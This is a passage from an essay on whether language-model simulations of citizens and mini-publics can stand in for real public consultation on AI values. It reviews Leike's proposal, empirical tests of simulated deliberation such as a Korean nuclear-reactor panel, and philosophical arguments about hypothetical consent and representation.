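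### Leike's simulated mini-publics

Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI at the time, proposed something much closer to what people think now. *사회적가치도입을위한제안* (Leike, 2023), the Korean translation of an English newsletter post, separates aligning an AI with its user from aligning it with a whole group. Aligning it with a group includes settling what people may use it for and how it should behave by default. Technology companies mostly settled such questions by themselves, and Leike worried that commercial incentives would end up determining the answers.

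The alternative is a mini-public, a small group of randomly chosen citizens who learn about a question, discuss it and reach a decision. Running a reasonably representative one costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and takes weeks or months. A mini-public could write a constitution for an AI system, but it could not judge every example that developers use to train the system on that constitution. Leike therefore wants people to keep making the important decisions and a cheap approximation to handle the rest. At 2023 prices, a dollar would have bought dozens of hours of simulated discussion.

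The plan has four steps:

1. Developers collect questions about values, such as whether the assistant should tell the worried parent what the teenager has been asking. They look for contested statements, grey areas in existing policies and controversial default behaviour, and leave out questions of fact or mathematics.
2. People from varied backgrounds deliberate on these questions, and the developers record what they say and decide. AI assistants gather information, answer factual questions and perhaps moderate, so that the people can concentrate on value judgements. Each participant also writes a page or two about the experiences and convictions behind their views. Leike prefers this to demographic details because people in the same demographic group often disagree.
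3. Developers train a language model to imitate each participant's contributions, given that participant's background.
4. For a new question, copies of the model with different backgrounds deliberate, and the system combines their conclusions into an answer.

Leike leaves open how to combine the simulated participants' views. The participants could talk until they found a compromise, or rank the options and vote. They could also use quadratic voting, in which casting *n* votes on a question uses *n*² credits, so a minority can put more of its credits toward the questions that matter most to it. Real voters might trade votes, which is hard to stop, but a developer can prevent simulated voters from doing so.

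#### Safeguards

Leike considers three ways to test the model. The first is the standard measure of how well it predicts the recorded text, which is a weak test because it depends more on getting the words right than the values. The second is to ask participants how well the model represents them. The third and best is to check whether a simulated mini-public reaches the same decision as a real one, but this is also the most expensive because somebody has to run the real one. Leike would keep checking a sample of results this way after the system was in use, which is possible only if the simulated backgrounds belong to real people who could come and deliberate.

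Developers could also repeat a deliberation with different participants or voting rules to see whether the answer changed. Leike imagines a button beside each ChatGPT answer that a user could press to object, starting a simulated deliberation on whether the answer was appropriate. The user could read the whole discussion and join in. If the simulated public disagreed with ChatGPT, the user could either keep the conversation private and discard the result or send the case to human reviewers, who might add it to the training data.

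#### Objections

Most people would have no part in the simulation. Leike replies that most people have no part in a real mini-public either, but concedes that anyone might be picked for one. The simulation could also include perspectives that a real mini-public lacks, even those of groups with no members. This advantage is doubtful because a developer can't check an imagined participant against a real person.

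Leike concedes more on responsibility and legitimacy. If a decision turns out badly, anyone can read the discussion that led to it, but there is nobody to blame, and developers can only retrain the model or adjust its settings. The public would also have to trust technology that most people do not understand to solve a problem that technology caused. Leike answers that an open record would still improve on what most companies were doing, and that people could learn to trust the process if evidence built up that it worked.

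Simulations may also be inaccurate, because language models carry stereotypes from their training data and may do badly on unusual views or on questions unlike the recorded ones. Leike thought the models of 2023 could not learn about a topic and change their minds as people do in a long discussion. A developer could make simulated participants more willing to compromise than real people, but this would make them less faithful. The developer could also make them better informed, but education tends to change people's values as well as their knowledge. Leike treats making simulated people wiser without replacing their values as an important unsolved problem.

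Leike describes the plan as a concrete step towards CEV, but moral progress would be no faster in the simulation than in society. If people's moral views changed, developers would record new deliberations and retrain the model. The plan gives up much of what Yudkowsky wanted, but researchers can test its predictions.

### A view that nobody holds yet

A person either has an answer to a survey question before anyone predicts it or can give one when asked, but they don't have a considered view until they have thought the matter through.

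| What the model predicts | How a researcher could check |
|---|---|
| Ana's answer today | Ask her |
| Ana's answer after three days of deliberation | Have her deliberate for three days, then ask her |
| Ana's answer if she knew everything relevant and had unlimited time to think | No observation would settle it |

Ana's view after three days might depend on who else was in the group, what the briefing left out and who spoke first. If two equally fair groups would have moved her in opposite directions, she has no single considered view for the second prediction to match.

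A high accuracy score can mislead here, as it does with digital twins. Suppose 60 of 100 people support a rule before deliberating. Afterwards, 15 supporters have switched to opposing it and 5 opponents have switched to supporting it, which leaves 50 in favour. A model that predicted no change would be right about 80 of the 100 people, although it contained no information about deliberation. A useful model has to predict who changes and in which direction, or at least how total support changes.

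Even these tests are unavailable for an idealised person. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted outcome and either allow it or stop it. But the judge's horror would not show that the prediction was wrong, since an American from 1800 would have been horrified by some things in the year 2000 that we regard as progress, such as interracial marriage. Repairing the system until the judge approved would also be risky because, according to Arbital, the first version to pass would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were hidden. Even a perfect prediction would describe only hypothetical consent.

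### The Shin-Kori test

In 2017, a panel of South Korean citizens considered whether the country should resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The organisers surveyed the panel before it received any information, after presentations and study materials, and after three days of deliberation. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) used this record to test whether language models could reproduce what happened.

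Jang and colleagues selected 498 real records from the first survey to match the panel's mix of initial opinion, sex and age. Each agent received one respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not that person's opinion of the reactors. The agents answered the survey, read a short summary of each side's case, and answered again. They then debated in 83 groups of six, speaking once in each of three rounds. The researchers ran the whole exercise with six language models. As a control, they repeated it with "sealed monologues", in which each agent spoke three times but saw only its own earlier words.

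The table shows the percentage who wanted to resume construction, among those who chose a side.

| | At the start | After information | After debate | After monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Real panel** | **57.0** | **59.3** | **59.2** | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
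| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

Only the Claude-Haiku-5.5 agents started with views close enough to the panel's for chance to explain the difference. Information made the panel slightly more favourable to the reactors but made the agents less favourable with five of the six models. After the debates, a majority in all six simulated publics favoured halting construction, the opposite of what the panel recommended.

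A forecast that copied the panel's first survey would have missed its final figure by 2.2 points, whereas the best simulated debate missed by 10.1. The panel's percentages look stable partly because they exclude the undecided, who fell from 35.8 to 3.3 per cent of the panel. Counting everyone, support for resuming construction rose from about 37 to 57 per cent, and support for halting it rose from about 28 to 39 per cent. Opinion therefore changed considerably during the deliberation, as about a third of the panel made up their minds. When Jang and colleagues let the agents reserve judgement, between 11 and 67 per cent did so at the start, depending on the model.

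The agents were better at ranking groups by how favourable they were. Where two groups in the real survey differed by more than 5 points, the models ordered them correctly in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons. Their estimates of support within each group were still off by 10 to 32 points on average.

#### Changing sides without hearing anyone

In the monologues, agents never saw one another's words, yet they ended within 9 points of the agents that debated. In four of the six models, they ended closer to the real panel than the debating agents did. Depending on the model, 14 to 35 per cent of agents changed their answer between reading the summaries and finishing the debate, compared with 12 to 35 per cent in the monologues. Most of the apparent persuasion could therefore have happened without any discussion.

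Jang and colleagues found the same pattern in debates on other policies among agents with invented Korean profiles. Across the six models, in groups that began with three agents on each side, 41 to 50 per cent of agents changed sides when they debated, and 39 to 44 per cent did when they talked only to themselves. With GPT-6-sol, groups usually ended up in nearly the same place whether they began unanimous for one side, evenly split, or unanimous for the other. The agents seem to have been moving towards the model's default answer. Hearing other agents made some difference in individual groups, mainly on the one question that had divided GPT-6-sol's agents before the debate.

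Most of this movement stopped when the researchers added one line to the prompt reminding each agent, at the start of the debate, which side it had chosen. The share who changed sides fell from 48 per cent to zero among GPT-6-sol agents, and from between 40 and 49 per cent to between 1 and 15 per cent in the other models. A developer could therefore produce a simulated public that changes its mind readily or hardly ever, and nothing in the simulation shows which is more realistic. In the reactor debates, telling agents their real counterparts' first answers brought the final figures closer to the panel's, but mostly because the agents took whichever side they were given.

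Agents also gave little weight to one another's arguments. Jang and colleagues presented each agent with an argument against its own position and varied only the label giving its source. With GPT-6-sol, 93 per cent of agents switched sides when the argument was labelled as their own previous statement, 75 per cent when it had no label, 34 per cent when it was attributed to an expert, and 18 per cent when it was attributed to another participant. In all six models, an argument was less persuasive when attributed to another participant than when it had no label. This is a problem for simulating deliberation, which requires agents to respond to one another's reasons.

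The models' knowledge of the real outcome does not explain the failure. All six could name the panel's recommendation when the researchers asked directly. When the researchers gave the reactors a fictional name, no model came more than 2 points closer to the panel's final result, and three moved further away. GPT-6-luna's final support for resuming construction fell from 45 to 19 per cent. Recognising the case may have brought some models closer to the panel's result.

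#### How far the result reaches

This was one poll in one country, and the simulation included much less than the real event. The agents were given two summaries of about 340 Korean characters each, while the panel had study materials, expert presentations, question-and-answer sessions and moderators. The organisers did not release individual records from the later surveys, so nobody can compare the change in an agent's answers with the change in its human counterpart's. Jang and colleagues also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning.

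Most importantly, they did not test what Leike proposed. Their agents had five facts about each person instead of a page or two in the person's own words, and no model had been trained on recordings of people deliberating. Richer profiles might help, as interviews did for Park and colleagues' digital twins. But in Jang and colleagues' separate survey of 640 invented Koreans, adding a life story to the demographic details did not bring the answers closer to those in national surveys. Training could teach a model how much people usually change their views and how much they listen, but fine-tuning digital twins made the variety of their answers realistic without matching views to the right people.

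The test is strong evidence against prompting an ordinary model with demographic profiles and treating the result as the public's considered judgement. It also shows what a trial of Leike's plan would need. Developers could train a model on recorded deliberations, leaving out whole topics, and then use it to predict the results of real mini-publics on those topics. The model would have to predict those results more accurately than a forecast of no change, and more accurately when it simulates debates than when it simulates monologues.

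### Good manners and shared reasons

A transcript can look like good deliberation even when nobody is persuaded. Jang and colleagues had two other language models score the policy debates for justification, respect and concern for the common good. On every measure except concern for the common good, groups in which no agent changed sides scored at least as well as groups in which many did.

*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) makes this the centre of a broader critique. Its evidence comes from 1,320 deliberations, each among five language-model agents, on 12 topics that real citizens' assemblies had discussed, and from 660 control runs without discussion. The agents averaged 2.94 on a 0-to-4 scale of discussion quality, compared with 2.98 for participants in a European deliberative poll.

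To measure whether a group reasons together, Flechtner uses the Deliberative Reason Index. Before and after deliberating, participants rate their agreement with a set of considerations, such as "patients should pay according to income", and rank a set of policies. For every pair of participants, *c* is the correlation between their ratings of the considerations and *p* is the correlation between their rankings of the policies. The index is:

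DRI = 1 − 2 × (average of |*c* − *p*| over all pairs)

Suppose Ana and Ben largely agree about the considerations (*c* = 0.5) but rank the policies rather differently (*p* = −0.3). The gap is 0.8, and their index is −0.6. If discussion brings their rankings closer, so that *p* rises to 0.4, the gap shrinks to 0.1 and the index rises to 0.8. The index can also be high when they disagree. If both correlations were −0.6, it would be 1, because their disagreement about policy would match their disagreement about what matters.

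The index rose by an average of 0.099 in the human assemblies. Among agents given explicit instructions on how to deliberate well, it rose by about 0.029 more than in the control runs, where agents only answered the survey twice. The gain was largest on a practical question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, and the index fell on two ethical questions, about Swiss healthcare reform and a begging policy in Uppsala, Sweden. This is discouraging for value specification, where the hard questions are more like the ethical ones. But with only 12 topics, the contrast between practical and ethical questions is suggestive at best.

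The agents also started out too similar. The average distance between two participants' answers was 18.8 for people and about 6.5 for agents. People moved closer together as they deliberated, while the agents moved slightly further apart. In the transcripts, agents rarely defended incompatible positions, and their apparent disagreements usually came from elaborating different parts of the same position.

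Flechtner tried to add the missing disagreement by sorting real participants' answers into five clusters and giving each agent the outlook of one cluster. This raised the distance between agents to 27.7, but the index did not improve. Agreement on considerations rose but agreement on policies did not, whereas in the human assemblies agreement on policies rose more. The pilot covered only 60 deliberations on three topics, and its groups were not typical of the assemblies. On one topic, the clusters contained 1, 2, 2, 10 and 14 people, so one participant's outlook got as many seats as the outlook of 14 others.

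Flechtner concludes that language models can support human deliberation, for example by translating or summarising information, but that nobody should treat their contributions as independent reasoning. Flechtner tested ordinary late-2025 models that had not been trained for deliberation, so a model built to Leike's plan might do better. The index measures only a pattern in people's answers and may miss things that matter in real assemblies, such as power and recognition. Even so, Jang and colleagues used different models, topics and measures from Flechtner's, and both studies found that agents could imitate the form of a good discussion without its usual effects.

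### Arguments for people to consider

Jang and colleagues leave open the more modest possibility that simulated debates could bring out arguments and perspectives for people to consider, without any claim about how many people hold them. In the GPT-6-sol debates, agents gave an average of 2.3 distinct reasons in their first turn and 4.1 by the end, and about three-quarters gave reasons for both sides.

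A developer could run many such debates about the worried parent and use them to prepare briefing materials for a real mini-public. The agents might point out that teenagers who expect the assistant to report them will stop asking it for help, or that the parent may be the source of the danger. The simulation could greatly exaggerate an argument's popularity without doing much harm, because the participants would weigh the argument for themselves.

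A missing argument would be a more serious problem, since participants might not notice it was missing. Such gaps are likely, because Flechtner's transcripts lack real disagreement. OpenAI's automated system for proposing Model Spec amendments also missed a concern that a human researcher noticed. Jang and colleagues could not test how complete their agents' arguments were, because the surveys they used recorded opinions but not reasons. A developer could test this by having people deliberate on a few of the same questions without the briefing and counting how many of their arguments the simulation missed.

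## Whether an accurate prediction could replace being asked

Every model described so far makes mistakes, and most objections to using one are about those mistakes. In *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024) treat these objections separately from others. They note that language models invent facts, fall behind when attitudes change and represent minority views badly, but accept that better models might fix these problems. They think replacing human participants would still conflict with the reasons for involving people at all.

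Suppose a developer has a model that always correctly predicts how each person would answer a question if asked at that moment. It is right about Ana, Ben and Chloe, and about every Hindu voter in Harrow East. The developer uses it to predict everyone's answer to the question about the worried parent, adopts the rule that most people would have chosen, and asks nobody. A vote of the whole public that day would have produced the same rule, so if anything is missing, it must be in how the developer arrived at the rule.

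### Agreements that nobody made

The best-known objection to imagined agreements is Dworkin's reply to the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society without knowing their own talents, tastes or ambitions, and argued that the principles they would choose are just. Dworkin replied in *The Original Position* (1973) that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". People's actual agreement to something is a reason to hold them to it, even if they misjudged their own interests, but the fact that they would have agreed is not a reason of the same kind.

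In one of Dworkin's examples, two poker players discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to abandon the hand, but the other, who is about to win, refuses. Even if the winner would have accepted such a rule before the game, this only draws attention to the real argument, which is that abandoning the hand is fair. Similarly, if a model predicts that 90 per cent of people would accept a rule about parents and teenagers, their reasons for accepting it may be good reasons for the rule, but the developer still cannot claim that a parent who objects has agreed to it.

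An imagined agreement can also be out of date. Dworkin describes an owner who would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday but learns on Tuesday that it is valuable. No court should force the owner to sell it for $100 on Wednesday. A perfect model avoids this problem only if the developer reruns it whenever people's circumstances or knowledge change.

Dworkin makes an exception for some cases where we can predict what a person would want. If a doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding, and has every reason to think he would accept a transfusion, that helps to justify giving him one. Dworkin thinks such a patient loses nothing by not being consulted. Unlike Rawls's argument, this example concerns what a particular person wants in his actual circumstances, and a perfect model of Ana would provide the same kind of evidence. Dworkin's objection therefore counts more heavily against Yudkowsky's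 coherent extrapolated volition, which predicts the wishes of an Ana who knows far more than the real one, than against such a model.

The exception does not cover a rule that applies to everybody, though. If 60 per cent of people would accept the rule, the other 40 per cent have not consented even hypothetically. After a real vote, the developer could at least tell them that they had the same say as everyone else. This matters much less when a choice depends almost entirely on what people want, as with how formally an assistant should address them.

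### Choosing and removing a representative

The eighteenth-century politician Edmund Burke thought a city could be represented in the British Parliament without electing anybody. Birmingham had no members of its own, but Burke considered it "virtually" represented because Bristol's members spoke for the trading interest the two cities shared, as Great Thinkers' *The Concept of Representation* explains. Even if Bristol's members had voted on every bill exactly as the people of Birmingham wished, those people could not have chosen the members or removed them if they changed course.

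The political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished four views of representation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, one of these, the formalistic view, concerns institutional arrangements and has two parts, authorisation and accountability. Accountability means that representatives must later answer to the people they act for. A prediction of Ana's view provides neither authorisation nor accountability. The developer could ignore the prediction or replace the model, and Ana would have no vote to withdraw.

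Pitkin thought representation involved more than these arrangements. According to the abstract of her chapter *Political Representation*, it also means acting in people's interest "in a manner responsive to their wishes". Imitating someone perfectly can be the wrong way to represent them in this sense. In Pitkin's example, Jones sends someone to a financial conference because he is bad with figures. Jones would have panicked and probably chosen badly. His representative has no duty to do the same, but a model that predicted Jones perfectly would reproduce his choice.

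*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) asks why a sophisticated AI process should not replace voting. One answer is that everyone can see how a vote treats people equally, but nobody can see this in the workings of a language model. Even if the model were perfect, people would need to know that it was, and the obvious way to find out is to ask some of them and compare their answers with the model's. Another is that voters give power on conditions and can take it back, whereas people who believed that a machine knew better than they did might stop feeling entitled to resist it.

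The philosophers Seth Lazar and Lorenzo Manuali likewise argued in 2024 against using language models in formal democratic decisions, whether to summarise public debate, combine opinions or represent voters by predicting their choices. They think that some parts of the democratic process are valuable apart from their results, and that people who disagree deeply need a fair and open procedure for settling the matter. They are more hopeful about using models to strengthen informal public life, where citizens look for information and hold leaders to account.

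All these arguments concern governments, and customers do not normally elect the people who design a product. The arguments still apply to a developer to the extent that its assistant affects people who cannot easily avoid it, such as a teenager whose parents chose the assistant.

### What people can do when somebody asks them

Agnew and colleagues base their objection on power. People who take part in a project can withhold their data, opt out, complain, resist, and report unethical conduct to a regulator or a journalist. Simulated participants can do none of this, so the developer gains whatever control the participants lose. Agnew and colleagues admit that much so-called participation gives people no real influence, which means that people lose less when simulation replaces a short paid survey than when it replaces an assembly that has a say in the outcome.

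They also argue that researchers understand an answer by imagining themselves in the participant's place, which is impossible with a machine. This objection is much weaker if the model is perfect, because its answer is Ana's, and a researcher can imagine being Ana.

#### Rejecting the question

People sometimes think the organisers have asked the wrong question. Ana might say the assistant should not keep a record of her son's questions at all. A perfect model could predict this reply if the developer let it answer freely, but the developer could then discard the prediction without anyone else knowing. A real participant can repeat the objection to others. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) warns that institutions may prefer simulation because actual participation is slower, more costly or "more resistant".

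Consultation does not guarantee this freedom either. According to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy*, citizens' assemblies have mostly worked on the questions their sponsors gave them. In Anthropic's experiment, moderators filtered the public's statements.

#### Changing one's mind

Being asked may lead people to reconsider their views. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), 746 Americans helped divide budgets among AI safety priorities. Each person went through three processes in random order. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents. In another, an agent interviewed them and then spoke for them in the discussion. In the third, a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the budget alone.

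Participants reallocated an average of 15.4 per cent of their preferred budget after taking part themselves, and 13.9 per cent after an agent spoke for them. The difference is statistically significant but small, and nobody measured how much people would have changed their budgets if they had simply answered twice.

A developer with a perfect model might predict what Ana would think after a discussion and base a rule on that view without holding the discussion. But Ana would still have her old opinion, so she would be living under a rule that she disagreed with and had never heard the reasons for.

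#### Taking part for its own sake

Participants in the same experiment rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they took part, 6.9 when an agent represented them and 6.1 with the single AI system. How accurately they thought the agent had represented them explained almost none of their preference for taking part. One reported having "no agency in the discussion despite the short interview". These results are the most direct evidence that people want something from consultation besides accuracy.

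But this evidence is limited. Fairness ratings did not differ significantly between taking part and having an agent. When Anthis and colleagues asked participants to compare agents with a discussion among humans, which none of them had experienced in the study, opinion split evenly. Every participant had also given their views in all three processes, so the study does not show how people would react to a prediction made without asking them anything.

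#### Finding out and withdrawing

Asking people also lets them know that a decision is coming. The teenager's family might otherwise never learn that the assistant has a rule about them. But the developer could publish the rule, so this is a poor argument for consulting everybody. The ability to withdraw an answer is harder to replace. Ana can take back an answer she gave, but a twin built from her data or from a single survey leaves her "no further say" in how it represents her, as the Cooperative AI Foundation points out. Correction tools such as Habermolt's answer this objection only for people who know they have a delegate.

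### The case for predicting without asking

Real consultation falls well short of what these arguments assume. About 8 to 13 per cent of people accept an invitation to a citizens' assembly, according to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy*. If organisers invite 10,000 people, they can expect roughly 800 to 1,300 volunteers. They can choose among the volunteers to match the population's age and education, but not its willingness to give up several weekends. A perfect model would count the other 9,000 or so as well. (It would also count anyone who had declined because they wanted nothing to do with the process.)

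Prediction also has advantages that do not depend on its accuracy. Agnew and colleagues reviewed 16 papers and products that proposed replacing participants. Fourteen cited speed or scale, eight cited cost, and six cited protecting people from harm, for example by sparing them the work of provoking an AI system into producing abusive text. Anthis and colleagues add that agents could discuss confidential information that a company or government cannot make public, or technical subjects that would take people a long time to learn.

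Officials already guess at what people want, often on very little evidence. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from a book by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, bases its case for AI proxies in politics on this. Elections are decided on a few prominent issues, and the winners work out for themselves what voters want on the rest. Ballot measures only let voters accept or reject fixed wording, so a popular idea can fail over a detail. A proxy that represented a voter's opinions could answer far more detailed questions all year round. More speculatively, millions of proxies could debate and vote on laws together.

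Schneier and Sanders argue that proxies could make politics more equal, because poorer people vote less often and using a proxy would take them little time. Proxies might also represent children and future generations. For future generations, though, perfect accuracy has no clear meaning, because people who do not exist yet have no answer to predict, and what they will want depends partly on what we decide.

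*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) likewise suggests that AI agents could represent people in lawmaking that affects them but that they are unable to follow. It adds that the law would have to protect any commitment to human participation from competitive pressure to replace people.

The most serious worry that *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* raises about proxies is that people form political preferences through education, discussion and debate, and may lose the habit if proxies argue for them and report the result. Accuracy would not prevent this, because the model would go on correctly predicting people's opinions as they gave them less and less thought. Cosmos Institute's *Politics Cannot be Simulated* similarly describes civic life as a way for people to take responsibility together for the conditions they share, as well as to make decisions. The essay concedes that modern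 politics is already far from this, so a proxy would be replacing something that many people rarely do.

### When a refusal would not count

A more radical defence is that some decisions need nobody's consent. Most people accept that a forced or uninformed "yes" does not count. In *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, the philosopher David Estlund suggests that a "no" may also have no effect if it would be morally wrong to refuse. The person is then under the authority just as if they had agreed, which Estlund calls normative consent. This applies even if nobody asked them, because refusing would have changed nothing.

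On this view, a developer may not need to ask whether its assistant should refuse to help a violent parent find a child in hiding. But the argument gives little support to predictive models, because it depends on whether people would be wrong to refuse consent, and a forecast of their answers cannot show that. If Ana could reasonably accept or reject a rule about contraception, Estlund agrees that her lack of consent is enough to free her from the authority, even if a perfect model predicts that she would have accepted the rule.

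Estlund also recognises that some wrongful refusals are still binding. A neighbour who won't let you fetch your dog from the yard, purely to annoy you, may be acting wrongly, but if the dog is safe you may still have to stay out. Estlund suggests that people have a stronger claim against interference than against duties to obey, but does not settle exactly which refusals are binding. An assistant that passes a teenager's questions to a parent is interfering with the teenager rather than giving an order, so the teenager's refusal is more likely to count. Edmundson (2011) doubts that normative consent can justify even a government's authority, and concludes that consent theories cannot establish a general duty to obey the state.

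### Three uses of a perfect model

The strength of the objections depends heavily on how the developer uses the predictions. It could use them to draft options for a public vote, to decide minor cases under principles that people have approved, or to settle the principles themselves.

| Objection | If the model is perfect | Drafting options | Minor cases | Principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It misrepresents small groups | Disappears | None | None | None |
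| Nobody agreed to the result | Remains | Weak | Weak if people approved the method | Strong |
| Nobody can verify the result | Remains until people know it is perfect | Weak | Moderate | Strong |
| People cannot remove whoever acts for them | Remains | Weak | Weak if they can appeal | Strong |
| People do not hear the arguments | Remains | Weak if they debate before voting | Weak | Strong |
| The developer chooses the questions | Gets worse | Strong | Moderate | Strong |

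Using predictions to draft proposals looks safest because people vote on the result, but accurate predictions also help a developer who wants to steer the vote. Suppose the options are to tell the parent, to refuse, or to tell only if the teenager is in danger (the danger rule). Ana prefers the danger rule, then refusing, then telling. Ben prefers telling, then the danger rule, then refusing. Chloe dislikes exceptions, so she prefers refusing, then telling, then the danger rule. By two votes to one, the danger rule beats refusing, refusing beats telling, and telling beats the danger rule, so a developer who predicted these preferences could steer the result by choosing which two options to put to a vote.

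If the three vote on two options first and then put the winner against the remaining one, whichever option enters last will win. A developer who knows their rankings can therefore get any of the three rules adopted by choosing the order of the votes, even if every vote is counted correctly. An inaccurate model would make this harder. Voters can protect themselves if they may add options and have a say in the voting procedure, which again requires asking them.

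A perfect model is best used for minor cases, provided people have actually approved both the principles and the use of predictions to apply them. Agnew and colleagues accept that people may want to give up their role in a project, and say that a truly inclusive process would ask them whether they do. Somebody must still decide which cases are minor. Schneier and Sanders would have a proxy consult its user when it is unsure, but a perfect model is never unsure, so it would never consult anyone. The developer would need to go back to people about important cases, however confident the model was.

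No earlier approval covers the principles themselves. The developer could use the model to predict whether people would mind having their answers predicted instead of being asked, but a predicted "no" would also be an answer that nobody had given.

Real consultation also leaves most people out, as Leike says of mini-publics, though anyone might be picked. The value of that chance depends on what participants can do. It was worth little in OpenAI's 2025 exercise, where participants never saw the resulting rules.
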